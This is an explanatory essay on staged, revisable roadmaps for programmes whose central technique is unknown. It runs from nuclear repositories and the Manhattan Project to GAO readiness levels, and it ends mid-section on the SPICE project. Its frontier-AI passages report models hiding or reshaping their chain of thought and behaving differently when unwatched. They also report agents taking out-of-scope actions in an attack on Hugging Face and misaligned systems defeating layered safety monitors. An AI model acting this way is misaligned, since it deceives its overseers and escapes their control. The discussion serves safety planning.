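# Staged, revisable roadmaps for AI programmes whose key techniques are not yet known

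## What is a revisable staged roadmap?

A revisable staged roadmap is a published plan for a long programme that divides the work into stages and fixes in advance how the plan may change. Planners use it for programmes that have to begin before anyone knows how to solve their central technical problem. A parliament has to vote a budget for such a programme, and a regulator has to decide what to permit, before engineers have the method on which both decisions depend. Waiting for the method rarely helps, because the research that might produce it also needs money and a timetable.

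Some of the most careful thinking about this problem concerns the disposal of high-level nuclear waste deep underground. The US Department of Energy asked an expert committee of the National Research Council how to develop a waste repository in stages. The committee's report, *One Step at a Time* (2003), compares a repository with a large dam. Engineers have long experience of building dams, they can inspect a dam throughout its life, and dam failures are obvious. But in 2003 nobody had operated a repository for high-level waste. Developing one takes at least several decades, and a failure might go unnoticed for centuries. The committee thought it difficult, if not impossible, to plan such a project clearly and reliably to its end.

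### The basic terms

A *roadmap* is a published plan that sets a programme's goals, order of work and expected dates. The International Energy Agency (IEA) had completed 20 roadmaps for energy technologies by the time it revised its guide to developing them. The revised guide, *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014), lists five components: goals, milestones, gaps and barriers, actions to overcome those barriers, and priorities with timelines. The IEA says organisations typically update a roadmap every two to five years, and sometimes sooner if progress or resources change.

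A *milestone* is a stated result by which people judge progress. The IEA ties every milestone to a date. When the technique is unknown, the date is often a guess, and a milestone can be set without one.

A *stage* is a bounded piece of the programme that ends in a decision point. A *decision point* is a review at which managers decide whether to continue, change course, repeat a stage, go back or stop. The National Research Council treats it as a process of analysis and consultation more than a moment in the calendar, and does not require work to halt meanwhile. For example, the operator of a waste repository might keep digging while reviewers study last year's measurements. A *gate* is a decision point that blocks the next stage until the programme has produced specified evidence, as when the operator may not bring in waste until a regulator has accepted those measurements.

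A *revision trigger* is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts a review of the roadmap before its scheduled date. An example is finding water in a tunnel that geologists expected to stay dry. Without an agreed trigger, a large change can enter a programme without formal review. The council gives the example of the titanium drip shield that the Department of Energy added to its design for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, after judging that the repository needed one to meet its performance goals. The committee thought this choice would have made a good unplanned decision point if the department had followed the full procedure.

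Revision is changing a plan because of new knowledge. *Slippage* is a missed date or a weakened goal that no new knowledge justifies. The two can look identical to outsiders because the date moves in both cases.

The remaining term is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The council wants it to set out its assumptions, discuss gaps in scientific understanding directly, and explain to non-experts how the system achieves safety. Besides calculations, a repository's safety case may draw on natural analogues, such as old geological formations that show how materials behave over very long periods. Managers re-examine the case at each decision point, partly to catch drift, in which many small decisions, each harmless on its own, together lead a programme onto an unsafe path.

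### Linear and adaptive staging

Every large project proceeds in stages, so the committee distinguished two kinds of staging. In *linear staging*, a project follows one fixed path to a fully defined end point. Managers check progress, cost and schedule at the milestones, and they reopen the path or the end point only when compelling evidence forces them to. In *adaptive staging*, managers use what they have learned to reset the path, and if need be the end point, at each decision point. The programme still starts with an overall design, which the council calls a reference framework, but everyone understands that it is provisional.

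A linear planner tries to think of all the options at the outset and picks one, while an adaptive planner expects to find new options along the way and keeps several open for as long as is practical. The National Research Council concedes that the difference is one of degree, and an adaptive programme can run many of its smaller tasks in a linear way.

Linear staging succeeded in the Apollo programme, which had one fixed goal, a landing on the Moon within the decade, and reached it on schedule. The earlier Mercury and Gemini flights had already demonstrated much, if not all, of the necessary technology. The International Space Station did worse under similar management. In 1984 NASA promised a large station within ten years for $8 billion. Eighteen years later it was still in development, and the committee expected a much less capable station to cost more than $40 billion. Two cases are not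 enough to isolate the effect of staging, and Apollo also had generous funding and steady political support, which the station lacked. The council's twelve questions for choosing between the approaches therefore cover controversy, funding and public trust as well as technical novelty.

Seven attributes define adaptive staging in the council's scheme:

| Attribute | What it requires | In an imagined repository programme |
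|---|---|---|
| Systematic learning | Managers design each stage to answer questions that they set out at its start. | Engineers heat a test tunnel to see how the rock behaves before they settle the spacing of the waste canisters. |
| Flexibility | Managers are able and willing to rethink earlier decisions when new information warrants it. | The tunnel runs hotter than the models predicted, and the designers space the canisters further apart. |
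| Reversibility | The programme keeps the option of returning to an earlier stage until it is complete. | Crews can bring canisters back to the surface if instruments detect water. |
| Transparency | Outsiders can follow decisions, and the reasons for them, more or less as they happen. | Residents can read why the operator wants to begin the next stage before it begins. |
| Auditability | The record is complete enough for someone to review a decision afterwards. | An inspector traces a ten-year-old choice of canister metal back to the corrosion data. |
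| Integrity | The operator does what it said it would do, and labels its assumptions and uncertainties as such. | The operator publishes the corrosion test that went badly beside the four that went well. |
| Responsiveness | The operator seeks out new information and outside views, and acts on them in good time. | The schedule leaves six months between stages for changing the design. |

A linear programme may have some of these, but the National Research Council insists that a programme is adaptive only if it has all seven, both during each stage and in the decisions between stages. It says little about why, but the reason is probably that some of them are inadequate without others. If managers have flexibility without auditability, they can lower a goal whenever it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders cannot distinguish revision from slippage. A programme that can learn but cannot reverse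 its decisions may discover a mistake too late to correct it, for example after sealing a tunnel. Without integrity, a transparent programme can give the public easy access to its records but include only selected results.

The condition is demanding and costs money early on. Keeping waste retrievable, for instance, requires equipment and storage space that the operator may never use. The committee expected reversal to become less likely as knowledge accumulates, but still wanted the option kept to the end. It also saw that opponents might deny a project the money for reversibility and then attack it for errors that nobody can undo.

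The scheme is less well supported than its tidy definitions suggest. The committee had little direct experience of staged programmes to draw on, so it relied on its members' combined judgment, and it called adaptive staging relatively untried. It thought the approach more likely to succeed than the linear one for repositories, but said that no management approach could guarantee success.

### Three kinds of ignorance

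"We do not know how to do this yet" can describe very different situations, and ordinary project planning copes well with some of them.

The mildest kind of uncertainty is about a quantity. A tunnelling crew knows how to bore a tunnel but not how fast it can dig through the rock. At 10 to 20 metres a day, a 3,000-metre tunnel takes between 150 and 300 days. The manager can promise day 300, or promise an earlier day and hold money in reserve, without changing the plan's structure.

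A choice among known techniques is harder but still manageable. Suppose engineers could seal the tunnel with clay or cement, and they give clay a 60% chance of passing the tests and cement 50%. The manager can fund only clay or fund both at once. Funding several rival techniques because nobody knows which will work is called *parallel paths*. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one material passes is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%. Testing cement as well as clay adds 20 percentage points, and the manager can compare that gain with the cost of the second trial. The gain is smaller if both materials would fail for the same reason.

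The hardest case is a technique that nobody has yet conceived. In ordinary risk management, managers list the risks, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and prepare a response. They can't include an unconceived technique in that list or in a decision tree. The standard method for drawing up technology roadmaps has the same gap. In the procedure of Sandia National Labs, a US government research laboratory, planners set targets for the system, identify the technology alternatives and their timelines, and then recommend which to pursue, so someone must be able to name the alternatives.

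A planner can assign a probability to any unknown, such as a 30% chance that somebody invents a workable method by 2035. That estimate can help the planner decide how much to spend on research overall, but it doesn't settle which equipment to order or what an inspector should look for. Adding spare time to the schedule doesn't settle those questions either.

Research on real projects draws similar distinctions. De Meyer, Loch and Pich, in *Managing Project Uncertainty*, studied 16 major projects in a range of industries and sorted the uncertainty they found into four categories. "Variation", in which a stable plan drifts in cost and time, is close to the uncertain quantity. "Foreseen uncertainty" covers influences that a team can identify without being sure they will occur, and a choice among known techniques fits there reasonably well. The other two, "unforeseen uncertainty" and "chaos",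 were the hardest to handle because they force a team to balance planning against learning. The same researchers' later book on these harder cases, *Managing the unknown*, argues that unforeseeable factors in novel projects make traditional planning and risk management insufficient. Linear methods still work well for some tasks in even the most novel programme, such as boring tunnels and comparing materials.

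### What is missing in frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and *alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The field lacks a dependable way to align systems more capable than the people who oversee them, or to verify that such systems are aligned. The two gaps are connected because developers train a system partly by judging its behaviour, and they judge it less well as its work becomes harder for them to understand.

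Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Scaling here means training AI with ever more computing power.

He sees generalization as the root difficulty. A developer teaches a system values in one set of situations and then relies on it in others, including situations in which the system believes that nobody is watching. Developers now use two main kinds of method, and he finds a weakness in each. One rewards the system during training when its actions fit a written specification of good behaviour. This works well in the average case but depends on how many situations the training covered. He cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents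 kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned. The other method steers the system towards the well-behaved part of the text from which it first learns. With enough further training on very hard objectives, however, the system can learn to adapt its well-meaning thoughts to fit the goal.

For verification, OpenAI's main bet has been to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working towards an answer. OpenAI never trains the model on what that reasoning looks like, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning,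 and much smarter even without writing it out. He hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that read a network's internal activity directly.

The essay gives no measurements that would let an outsider check the decline, so the claim rests on Pachocki's word. He knows other companies' work less well than his own, and a company that has slowed down has an interest in its rivals slowing down too. But he has access to OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the admission hardly helps the company sell its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, which he describes as significantly better aligned than its predecessor. His testimony is therefore strong evidence for the narrower claim that existing techniques are not yet enough.

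Meanwhile, OpenAI has made commitments that the technique does not yet support. On the day the essay appeared, it reported 3.1 workdays of AI agents' labour for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). More than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). But the company is building an automated AI researcher and wants its help with alignment.

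Pachocki's remedy resembles a staged plan. He wants developers to build safety cases step by step for more capable systems, and he wants voluntary company policies to become widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet to continue development. The voluntary policies already rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or make a decision.

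The uncertainty here is partly about which known techniques to use, since developers can test and compare the training methods and monitors they already have. Developers do not know whether some improved version of these will work for much more capable systems, or whether those systems will need a technique nobody has thought of. Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization and probably will not have one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". If he is right, developers may have to build some of the systems they cannot yet verify in order to learn how to verify them.

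## How is work scheduled when the technique is unknown?

Nobody can reliably predict when an unknown technique will be found, but planners can schedule the work around it. They can plan backwards from the goal to find the gaps, run several attempts in parallel, match the management style to the kind of uncertainty, and test the plan's assumptions in a sensible order. A large programme can use all four methods at once.

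### Planning backwards from the goal

A plan that starts from today's abilities tends to fill up with work that people already know how to do. To avoid this, a planner can describe the end state, ask what must be in place just before it, and repeat the question until the chain reaches the present.

Suppose an AI company wants to let an automated researcher run experiments for a month without a person checking each one. Worked backwards, the plan might look like this:

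1. Reviewers accept a safety case for unsupervised work.
2. The company shows that the system behaves the same way whether or not it believes that anyone is watching.
3. Researchers have a test that the system cannot recognise as a test.
4. Researchers have the staff, computing power and older AI systems they need to try out candidate tests.

If nobody knows how to do step 3, the planner keeps it in the plan and marks it as unsolved, as the semiconductor industry's roadmap did with manufacturing problems that had no known solution. The mark distinguishes step 3 from ordinary scheduled tasks. A useful entry records what the missing technique must achieve and which other steps depend on it. In this plan, steps 1 and 2 have to wait for the test, but work on step 4 can start at once.

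Dates can be unreliable even when a plan has no gaps. If five consecutive stages each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. When one of the stages is a gap, the planner has no reliable percentage for that stage. It is more honest to give dates for the work before the gap and only durations for the work after it, such as "18 months after a working test exists".

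### Parallel paths

Once planners have found a gap, they need to decide how many attempts to fund. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied this question for the Air Force in the 1950s. One of them, Richard Nelson, recommended parallel projects when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody could be sure which alternative was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system (*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, 1959).

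Nelson (1961) illustrates the idea with a new fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) works through again. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops a good design if it has one and a poor one otherwise.

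With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100), or 88. The table gives the results for other numbers of prototypes. Its last column adds $1 million for every month the Air Force has to wait.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
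| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a poor design. Three are best if each month of delay costs $1 million.

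The last row comes from Scherer, who objects that Nelson compared only simultaneous prototypes and ignored the option of building another only if the first disappoints. Building up to three prototypes in turn costs about $10 million less than building three at once but takes 19 months longer. Building them together is therefore worthwhile only if each month of delay costs more than about $540,000.

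Scherer's other calculations support making more attempts when success is more valuable or each attempt is less likely to succeed. They also support mixing the two schedules. In one example, each project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance that at least one works. The cheapest schedule starts six projects in the first period and, if they all fail, starts more in each later period, reaching 17 in the sixth. Running projects in turn becomes even more attractive if researchers learn from the failures.

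These calculations, like the earlier example of clay and cement, treat the attempts as independent. Three techniques that each have a 30% chance of working then give a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one works, and six give 88%.

Now suppose that all the techniques depend on one assumption that is 60% likely to be true. If it is true, each technique has a 50% chance of working, and if it is false, none can work. Each technique still has a 30% chance overall (0.6 × 0.5). But the chance that at least one of three techniques works is now only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or 53%, and with six it is 59%. No number of techniques can raise it above 60%.

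The diversity of the assumptions matters more than the number of projects. Three techniques that depend on three separate assumptions have a 66% chance of success, which is better than a hundred techniques that share one. If a funder divides six projects equally between two independent assumptions instead of basing them all on one, the chance of success rises from 59% to 77%. Scherer warns that trials may share assumptions when a single organisation runs all of them and favours certain broad approaches.

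The same arithmetic applies to layers of protection around an AI system, which are added in the hope that at least one will hold. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. They point out that if every technique failed under the same conditions, using several would add no protection. The publication Foom, which interviewed Dung about the study, reported that companies' usual safety methods tend to fail together in some fairly predictable scenarios. These methods may share the assumption that worries Pachocki, that good behaviour will generalize beyond the training.

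A capable, misaligned system might also deliberately defeat several defences. The essay *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) acknowledges this risk but argues that the system would not know exactly which defences its developers had installed. That argument gets weaker as AI agents take over more of the research, since some of them may help build the defences.

### Planning, learning or selection

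Parallel attempts are wasteful if one good plan would do. In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002) present a mathematical model of when a plan is enough. In the model, a project's payoff depends on the state of the world and the team's actions. The team has a list of events it thinks possible, a probability for each, and a theory of what its actions will cause.

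The team's information is adequate if two conditions hold. Each action must have the same payoff in any two situations that the team treats as the same event, and the team's theory must be consistent with what its actions cause. The team can then work out in advance the best response to each signal it might receive. The researchers call this "instructionism", but "planning" is a simpler name. It includes contingency plans and decision trees as well as fixed schedules.

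Information can be inadequate because the team is unaware of some event or cause, or because so many factors interact that nobody can predict the result. Pich and his colleagues say the team can then either learn, which means changing its list of events or its theory during the project, or select, which means making several attempts and keeping the one that turns out best.

Ladera Ranch, a construction project in southern California, shows how learning differs from contingency planning. The builders knew they might find wet soil, which takes more digging and longer to settle, so they could prepare for it. When they found prehistoric ruins or a rare plant instead, they had no prepared response and had to redraw the plan. The lunar module, for which NASA pursued several solutions in the 1960s, is an example of selection.

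Each approach needs a different kind of plan and a different way of judging people:

| Approach | When it fits | What the plan contains | How managers judge a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The team can list the events that matter and predict the effects of its actions. | A full schedule with reserves and prepared responses | By whether it meets its targets |
| Learning | Surprises are likely, and the team has time to learn from them. | Detailed tasks for the next step and a rough outline after that | By how well it solves problems and what it has learned |
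| Selection | Nobody can predict which attempt will do best, or learning would take too long. | Several trial projects and a standard that the winner must meet | By the success of the whole programme, so that losing teams also share the reward |

The last column affects whether the scheme works in practice. A team that expects to be punished for missing a target has a reason to hide unexpected results that others could learn from. If only the winning team is rewarded, rival teams have little reason to share their results.

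Programmes often combine strategies, for example by running several attempts and learning from each. The researchers admitted that they had no precise rules for choosing among the strategies and that their theory still needed testing on real projects. To argue that their list is complete, they pointed to evolution, which has produced fixed responses, animals that learn, and species that survive by having many varied offspring. The parallel is suggestive, but a species can thrive even when it loses most of its offspring, and few programmes can survive failing that often.

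Choosing between techniques also requires a way to tell which one works best. Some companies find out which product is best only by selling several. Developers cannot yet dependably verify AI alignment, so several rival techniques might all appear to succeed, and nobody could tell which of them had. Research on verification therefore needs to be scheduled early, before any decision that depends on comparing alignment techniques.

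### Testing the assumptions

Even a plan with clearly marked gaps contains assumptions that nobody has noticed. Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan designed *discovery-driven planning* to expose such assumptions in new business ventures. Their paper *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995) opens with expensive failures such as Zapmail, a fax product that cost Federal Express $600 million before the company dropped it.

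In their method, managers start with the profit a venture needs and work backwards. Suppose they need $1 million at a profit margin of 10%. They must then sell $10 million worth of goods and keep costs to $9 million. If each item sells for $100, the plan assumes that people will buy 100,000 of them at that price. Managers write down each assumption like this, schedule a test of it at a milestone, and postpone large commitments until the results are in.

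Christensen (2008), in *Innovation Killers*, observes that teams usually know what figures will win them funding, so they revise their assumptions until the forecast is good enough. Starting with the required result also removes this temptation. An article in Fortune (2016) recommends the method for public policy too. The writer had studied large corporate failures and found that people quickly came to treat assumptions as facts once senior leaders had backed them.

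The order of the tests matters as well. Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan (2008), in *Technical Note*, define success in uncertain projects as the most useful learning for the least money, which usually means starting with cheap tests. Imagine a technique that can work only if three assumptions are true:

- A $1 million test has a 50% chance of showing that assumption A is false.
- A $10 million test has a 20% chance of showing that assumption B is false.
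- A $100 million test has a 10% chance of showing that assumption C is false.

A team that starts with the cheapest test and stops at the first failure can expect to spend $46 million (1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 100). If it runs the tests in the opposite order, it can expect to spend about $110 million.

To keep expected spending as low as possible, the team divides the cost of each test by its chance of exposing a fatal flaw, and starts with the lowest result. A $5 million test with a 50% chance should therefore come before a $1 million test with a 1% chance, even though it costs more.

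Testing an assumption early is especially valuable when several projects share it. Suppose six projects, at $10 million each, all depend on an assumption that is 60% likely to be true, and a $2 million experiment can settle whether it is. A funder who starts all six immediately spends $60 million. Running the experiment first, and starting the projects only if the assumption holds, lowers expected spending to $38 million (2 + 0.6 × 60) without changing the chance of success.

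The method covers only assumptions that somebody has thought of, and a list of famous failures can't show that it would have prevented them. Some assumptions may also have no easy test, such as the assumption that a safety technique will work on an AI system much more capable than any yet built.

### The Manhattan Project

The US programme that built the first atomic bombs is the classic case of pursuing several approaches in parallel. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) examines how the programme's managers did this.

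The leaders of the Manhattan Project had little hope of making an ordinary plan. In October 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for one bomb. They said to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

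A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate, or plutonium, which engineers had to make in reactors. According to Scherer, in May 1942 the government was supporting five ways of producing the material, at an estimated cost of about $100 million each. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that managers who dropped some of them early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

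The bomb's design was also uncertain. A "gun" bomb fires one piece of material into another, while an "implosion" bomb uses explosives to crush a core inwards. The main paths developed as follows:

| Path | Role early in the project | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge separation of uranium | One of the favourites in December 1941 | Managers cancelled its production plant in November 1942. |
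| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | Most promising method | It became the last step of a combined process. |
| Gaseous diffusion of uranium | Competitor to electromagnetic separation | It became the middle step. |
| Thermal diffusion of uranium | Discarded | Managers added it in 1944, and it became the opening step. |
| Plutonium production | Backup for uranium | It supplied the Nagasaki bomb. |
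| Gun design | Top priority, for both materials | It worked only for uranium and became the Hiroshima bomb. |
| Implosion design | Backup for the gun | It became the Nagasaki bomb. |
| Fusion bomb | Small long-term research effort | Its designers never expected it to be ready during the war. |

The backups became essential in 1944. In April the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples made in a different machine. In a gun bomb, this would start the chain reaction before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the project's leaders had accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. Uranium separation was also going badly, so the project had no bomb design that worked with plutonium and too little uranium for a gun bomb.

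Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, moved most of its resources to implosion within two weeks. In case the new measurements were wrong, he wanted the laboratory to wind down part of the gun work so that, for the next month, it could resume that work with a delay of no more than a month.

To rescue the uranium path, he suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant. By April 1945 the project had its best arrangement, with uranium passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

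Lenfle thinks that earlier theorists missed the importance of these decisions. They assumed that managers would pursue several techniques in parallel and eventually choose one of the original set. Groves and Oppenheimer also moved resources between techniques, combined rivals and brought back one they had rejected. They could combine the uranium methods because each produced uranium at a different level of enrichment, so one plant could use another's output. When rival techniques can't be combined this way, managers may only be able to pick one or finish several.

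The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and few programmes have that much money or a president's full support. Lenfle replies that plentiful resources made it easier to run many trials, but that unforeseeable uncertainty, the underlying problem, also occurs outside wartime. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020), Lenfle and Loch say that the first ballistic missile projects also combined parallel trials with trial and error. Those projects were military priorities too, so they are weak evidence that the approach works with less money.

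Scherer's civilian examples are a better answer. DuPont made 81 related compounds in 1934 in the search that led to nylon, and took only five into further experiments. A programme can afford to try many paths if it drops most of them while they are still cheap. But these are all success stories, and Scherer found no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel paths.

The wartime urgency is harder to set aside. Lenfle thinks that with more time the managers would probably have done more basic research before starting development. Groves had plants built from very little laboratory data and refused to wait for proof of one step before starting the next. He accepted the risk because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and a failed production method would mainly have wasted money and time. A developer of very capable AI has a weaker case for building first and checking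 later, because the system could do serious harm if the safety technique fails.

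## What should a programme have to show before the next stage?

When building first and checking later is too risky, a programme's managers have to state in advance what evidence they will require before each new stage. This is difficult because people under pressure to meet a target can often meet it without achieving its purpose.

### Kinds of milestone

Most milestones name a date, an activity, a result or a capability threshold. Suppose an AI company needs a safety test that an AI system cannot recognise as a test, the unsolved step in the earlier example of planning backwards. It could meet any kind of milestone and still have no useful test:

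| Kind | Example | How the company could meet it in letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Finish the test by 30 June." | On 30 June it declares whatever it has to be version one. |
| Activity | "Launch a project to develop the test." | It announces a team, then moves the members to other work a month later. |
| Result | "Show that the system cannot tell the test from real use." | Researchers ask the system whether this is a test and believe it when it says no. |
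| Capability threshold | "Have the test ready before any system can do a month of research alone." | Evaluators give the system poor tools, so it never seems to reach the threshold. |

Before the next stage, a programme should have to show a result, preferably one measured in a way that somebody outside the team has defined. Dates help other people plan, and a research manager can at least control activities, but meeting a date or completing an activity is not evidence that a technique works. The result becomes necessary when a system reaches a set capability threshold, which suits unpredictable fields because nobody has to forecast when that will happen.

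The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the most expensive American weapons programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes, which the Department of Defense expects to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Two of the programmes that GAO examined closely had officially postponed their first usable capability by more than a year. Eight others had postponed the tests and reviews that come before it, but had not moved the date for the capability to match. In October 2024, the Air Force declared its KC-46A tanker aircraft ready for initial operation, but the programme still lacks some of the required assets.

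Managers can also weaken a gate by controlling what it assesses. For example, a programme can easily satisfy a rule that all its critical technologies must be mature if it hasn't identified any. Since 2018, 11 programmes have started on the department's fast-track route without identifying their critical technologies. One of them, the XM30 infantry combat vehicle, identified them only after seven years, and the Army then rated several as immature.

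### Readiness levels and stage-gates

Engineers often express a required result as a *technology readiness level*. NASA devised this scale, which runs from one to nine and rates a technology by how realistic the conditions were in which it was shown to work. The definitions below condense those in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). The right-hand column applies them to an imagined monitor that detects when an AI system is lying.

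| Level | What researchers or engineers have done | The imagined monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported basic principles | A paper shows that a model's internal activity changes when it gives false answers. |
| 2 | Proposed an application, without proof | Someone suggests building a lie detector. |
| 3 | Tested separate elements in a laboratory | The detector works on one small model answering quiz questions. |
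| 4 | Made rough components work together in a laboratory | The detector and an alarm run on recorded conversations. |
| 5 | Tested better components in a simulated environment | The monitor watches an AI agent in a mock office network. |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | A nearly finished monitor watches a current model do realistic tasks in a closed network. |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment | It watches agents doing real work inside the company. |
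| 8 | Finished the technology and qualified it by testing | The final version passes its acceptance tests. |
| 9 | Used the finished technology on real missions | It monitors customers' agents every day. |

GAO treats readiness level 7 as mature enough to start developing a product, whereas the Department of Defense accepted level 6 in 2006. GAO makes an exception for satellites, which it counts as mature at level 6 because engineers can hardly test a prototype in space before launching it. Safety techniques for future AI have a similar problem. A monitor might reach level 7 on today's systems, but nobody can demonstrate it on a much more capable system until that system exists. A programme therefore has to state which system a readiness level applies to, and the monitor may drop back to level 5 or 6 with a new generation of AI.

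A readiness level describes the evidence but does not specify who should act on it. The business researcher Robert Cooper addressed that problem in a 1990 article on *stage-gate* systems for developing new products. At each gate, senior managers compare the team's agreed deliverables with criteria they set beforehand. If they let the project continue, they also commit the money for the next stage. The process limits losses because the company spends little until it knows more, but it only works if managers sometimes stop projects.

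GAO combines the two ideas in three "knowledge points". Before development starts, the technologies should work in their intended environment. By the design review, about halfway through development, engineers should have completed at least 90% of their drawings. Before production starts, the factory should be able to make parts of consistent quality. GAO separates inventing a technology from developing a product because "invention cannot be scheduled". It wants research organisations to invent the technology, with room for delays and surprises, and product managers to take over once it works.

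### Weapons programmes that started too early

GAO's 2006 report also has a much-quoted comparison between weapons programmes that began with mature technologies and those that began with immature ones. GAO assessed 52 programmes and, for 30 of them, had data on how mature the technology was at the start of development. Officials in each programme office rated their own critical technologies on the readiness scale. GAO counted a programme as mature only if all its critical technologies had reached the required level. It measured how far each programme's development costs had risen above the first full estimate.

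| Required level | Programmes that met it | Cost growth if they met it | Cost growth if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 (GAO) | 10% | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| Level 6 (Department of Defense) | 23% | 18.8% | 34.6% |

The familiar contrast between 5% and 35% is therefore accurate, but the low figure probably comes from only about three programmes (10% of 30). A year later, GAO reported growth of 2.6% for mature programmes and 32.3% for immature ones. This is only weak confirmation, because consecutive assessments cover many of the same programmes.

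The second row of the table suggests that the last step in readiness matters a great deal. About four programmes met the lower standard but not the higher one. If GAO's averages counted all programmes equally, the costs of those four must have grown by roughly 30% or slightly more, almost as much as the rest. This is a rough inference, because it rests on very few cases and GAO weighted at least some of its averages by programme size.

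Immature technology could plausibly raise costs because, when a component turns out not to work, engineers have to redesign everything that depends on it while a large workforce waits. The timing of overruns fits this account. In 29 programmes that had finished development, costs rose by 28.3% on average, and about 70% of that increase came after the average design review.

But the two groups of programmes also differed in other ways. The 2005 edition of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* gives the F/A-22, a stealth fighter, as an example of technology that matured late and costs that grew a lot, while the JASSM, a cruise missile, had early knowledge and little cost growth. An ambitious project is more likely to need immature technology and more likely to overrun for unrelated reasons, such as the difficulty of making thousands of new parts work together.

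Programmes also chose whether to wait. In 2003 the department adopted a policy based on GAO's approach, but in 2006 GAO found that nearly 80% of the programmes it reviewed had not fully followed the process before committing to development. Those that did may have had better managers or less political pressure to hurry.

Measuring overruns against the official estimate also makes waiting look better. A weapon might need $100 million of research to make a technology work and $900 million of further development, costing taxpayers $1 billion whenever the programme officially starts. If the research comes first, the programme starts with an estimate of $900 million and finishes on budget. If managers start the programme early, wrongly assuming that the technology is ready, they make the same estimate and overrun by 11%.

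So the comparison is good evidence that early estimates are unreliable when the technology is immature, but weaker evidence that waiting saves money. GAO did not check most of the readiness ratings or try to trace the cause of each overrun. A better test would compare similar weapons and include what each one cost before its official start.

The 2026 assessment looks at the fast-track route, which the department intends programmes to complete in five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies, some only at level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven still have immature technologies. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full production within five years. But it had an easier task, because it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s.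 GAO recommended that fast-track programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

GAO has also become more critical of linear staging. It found that programmes with requirements fixed years in advance risk delivering expensive systems that are already obsolete. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and more than $7 billion. Leading companies instead adjust their requirements as they learn what works, and keep checking whether the product is still worth investing in. At each gate, reviewers of an uncertain programme should therefore ask whether the goal is still worth pursuing as well as whether the technology is ready.

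### SPICE and the public

A technically ready project may still lack public consent. Britain's research councils, which fund science with public money, used a gate to address this in SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). The £1.6 million project began in 2010 and studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

Its engineers planned to raise a hose to a height of 1 km with a helium balloon and pump water through it. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* gives the planned rate as 100 kg an hour. The water posed little danger, but the experiment was controversial because a similar hose 20 km long could one day spray sulphur into the stratosphere.

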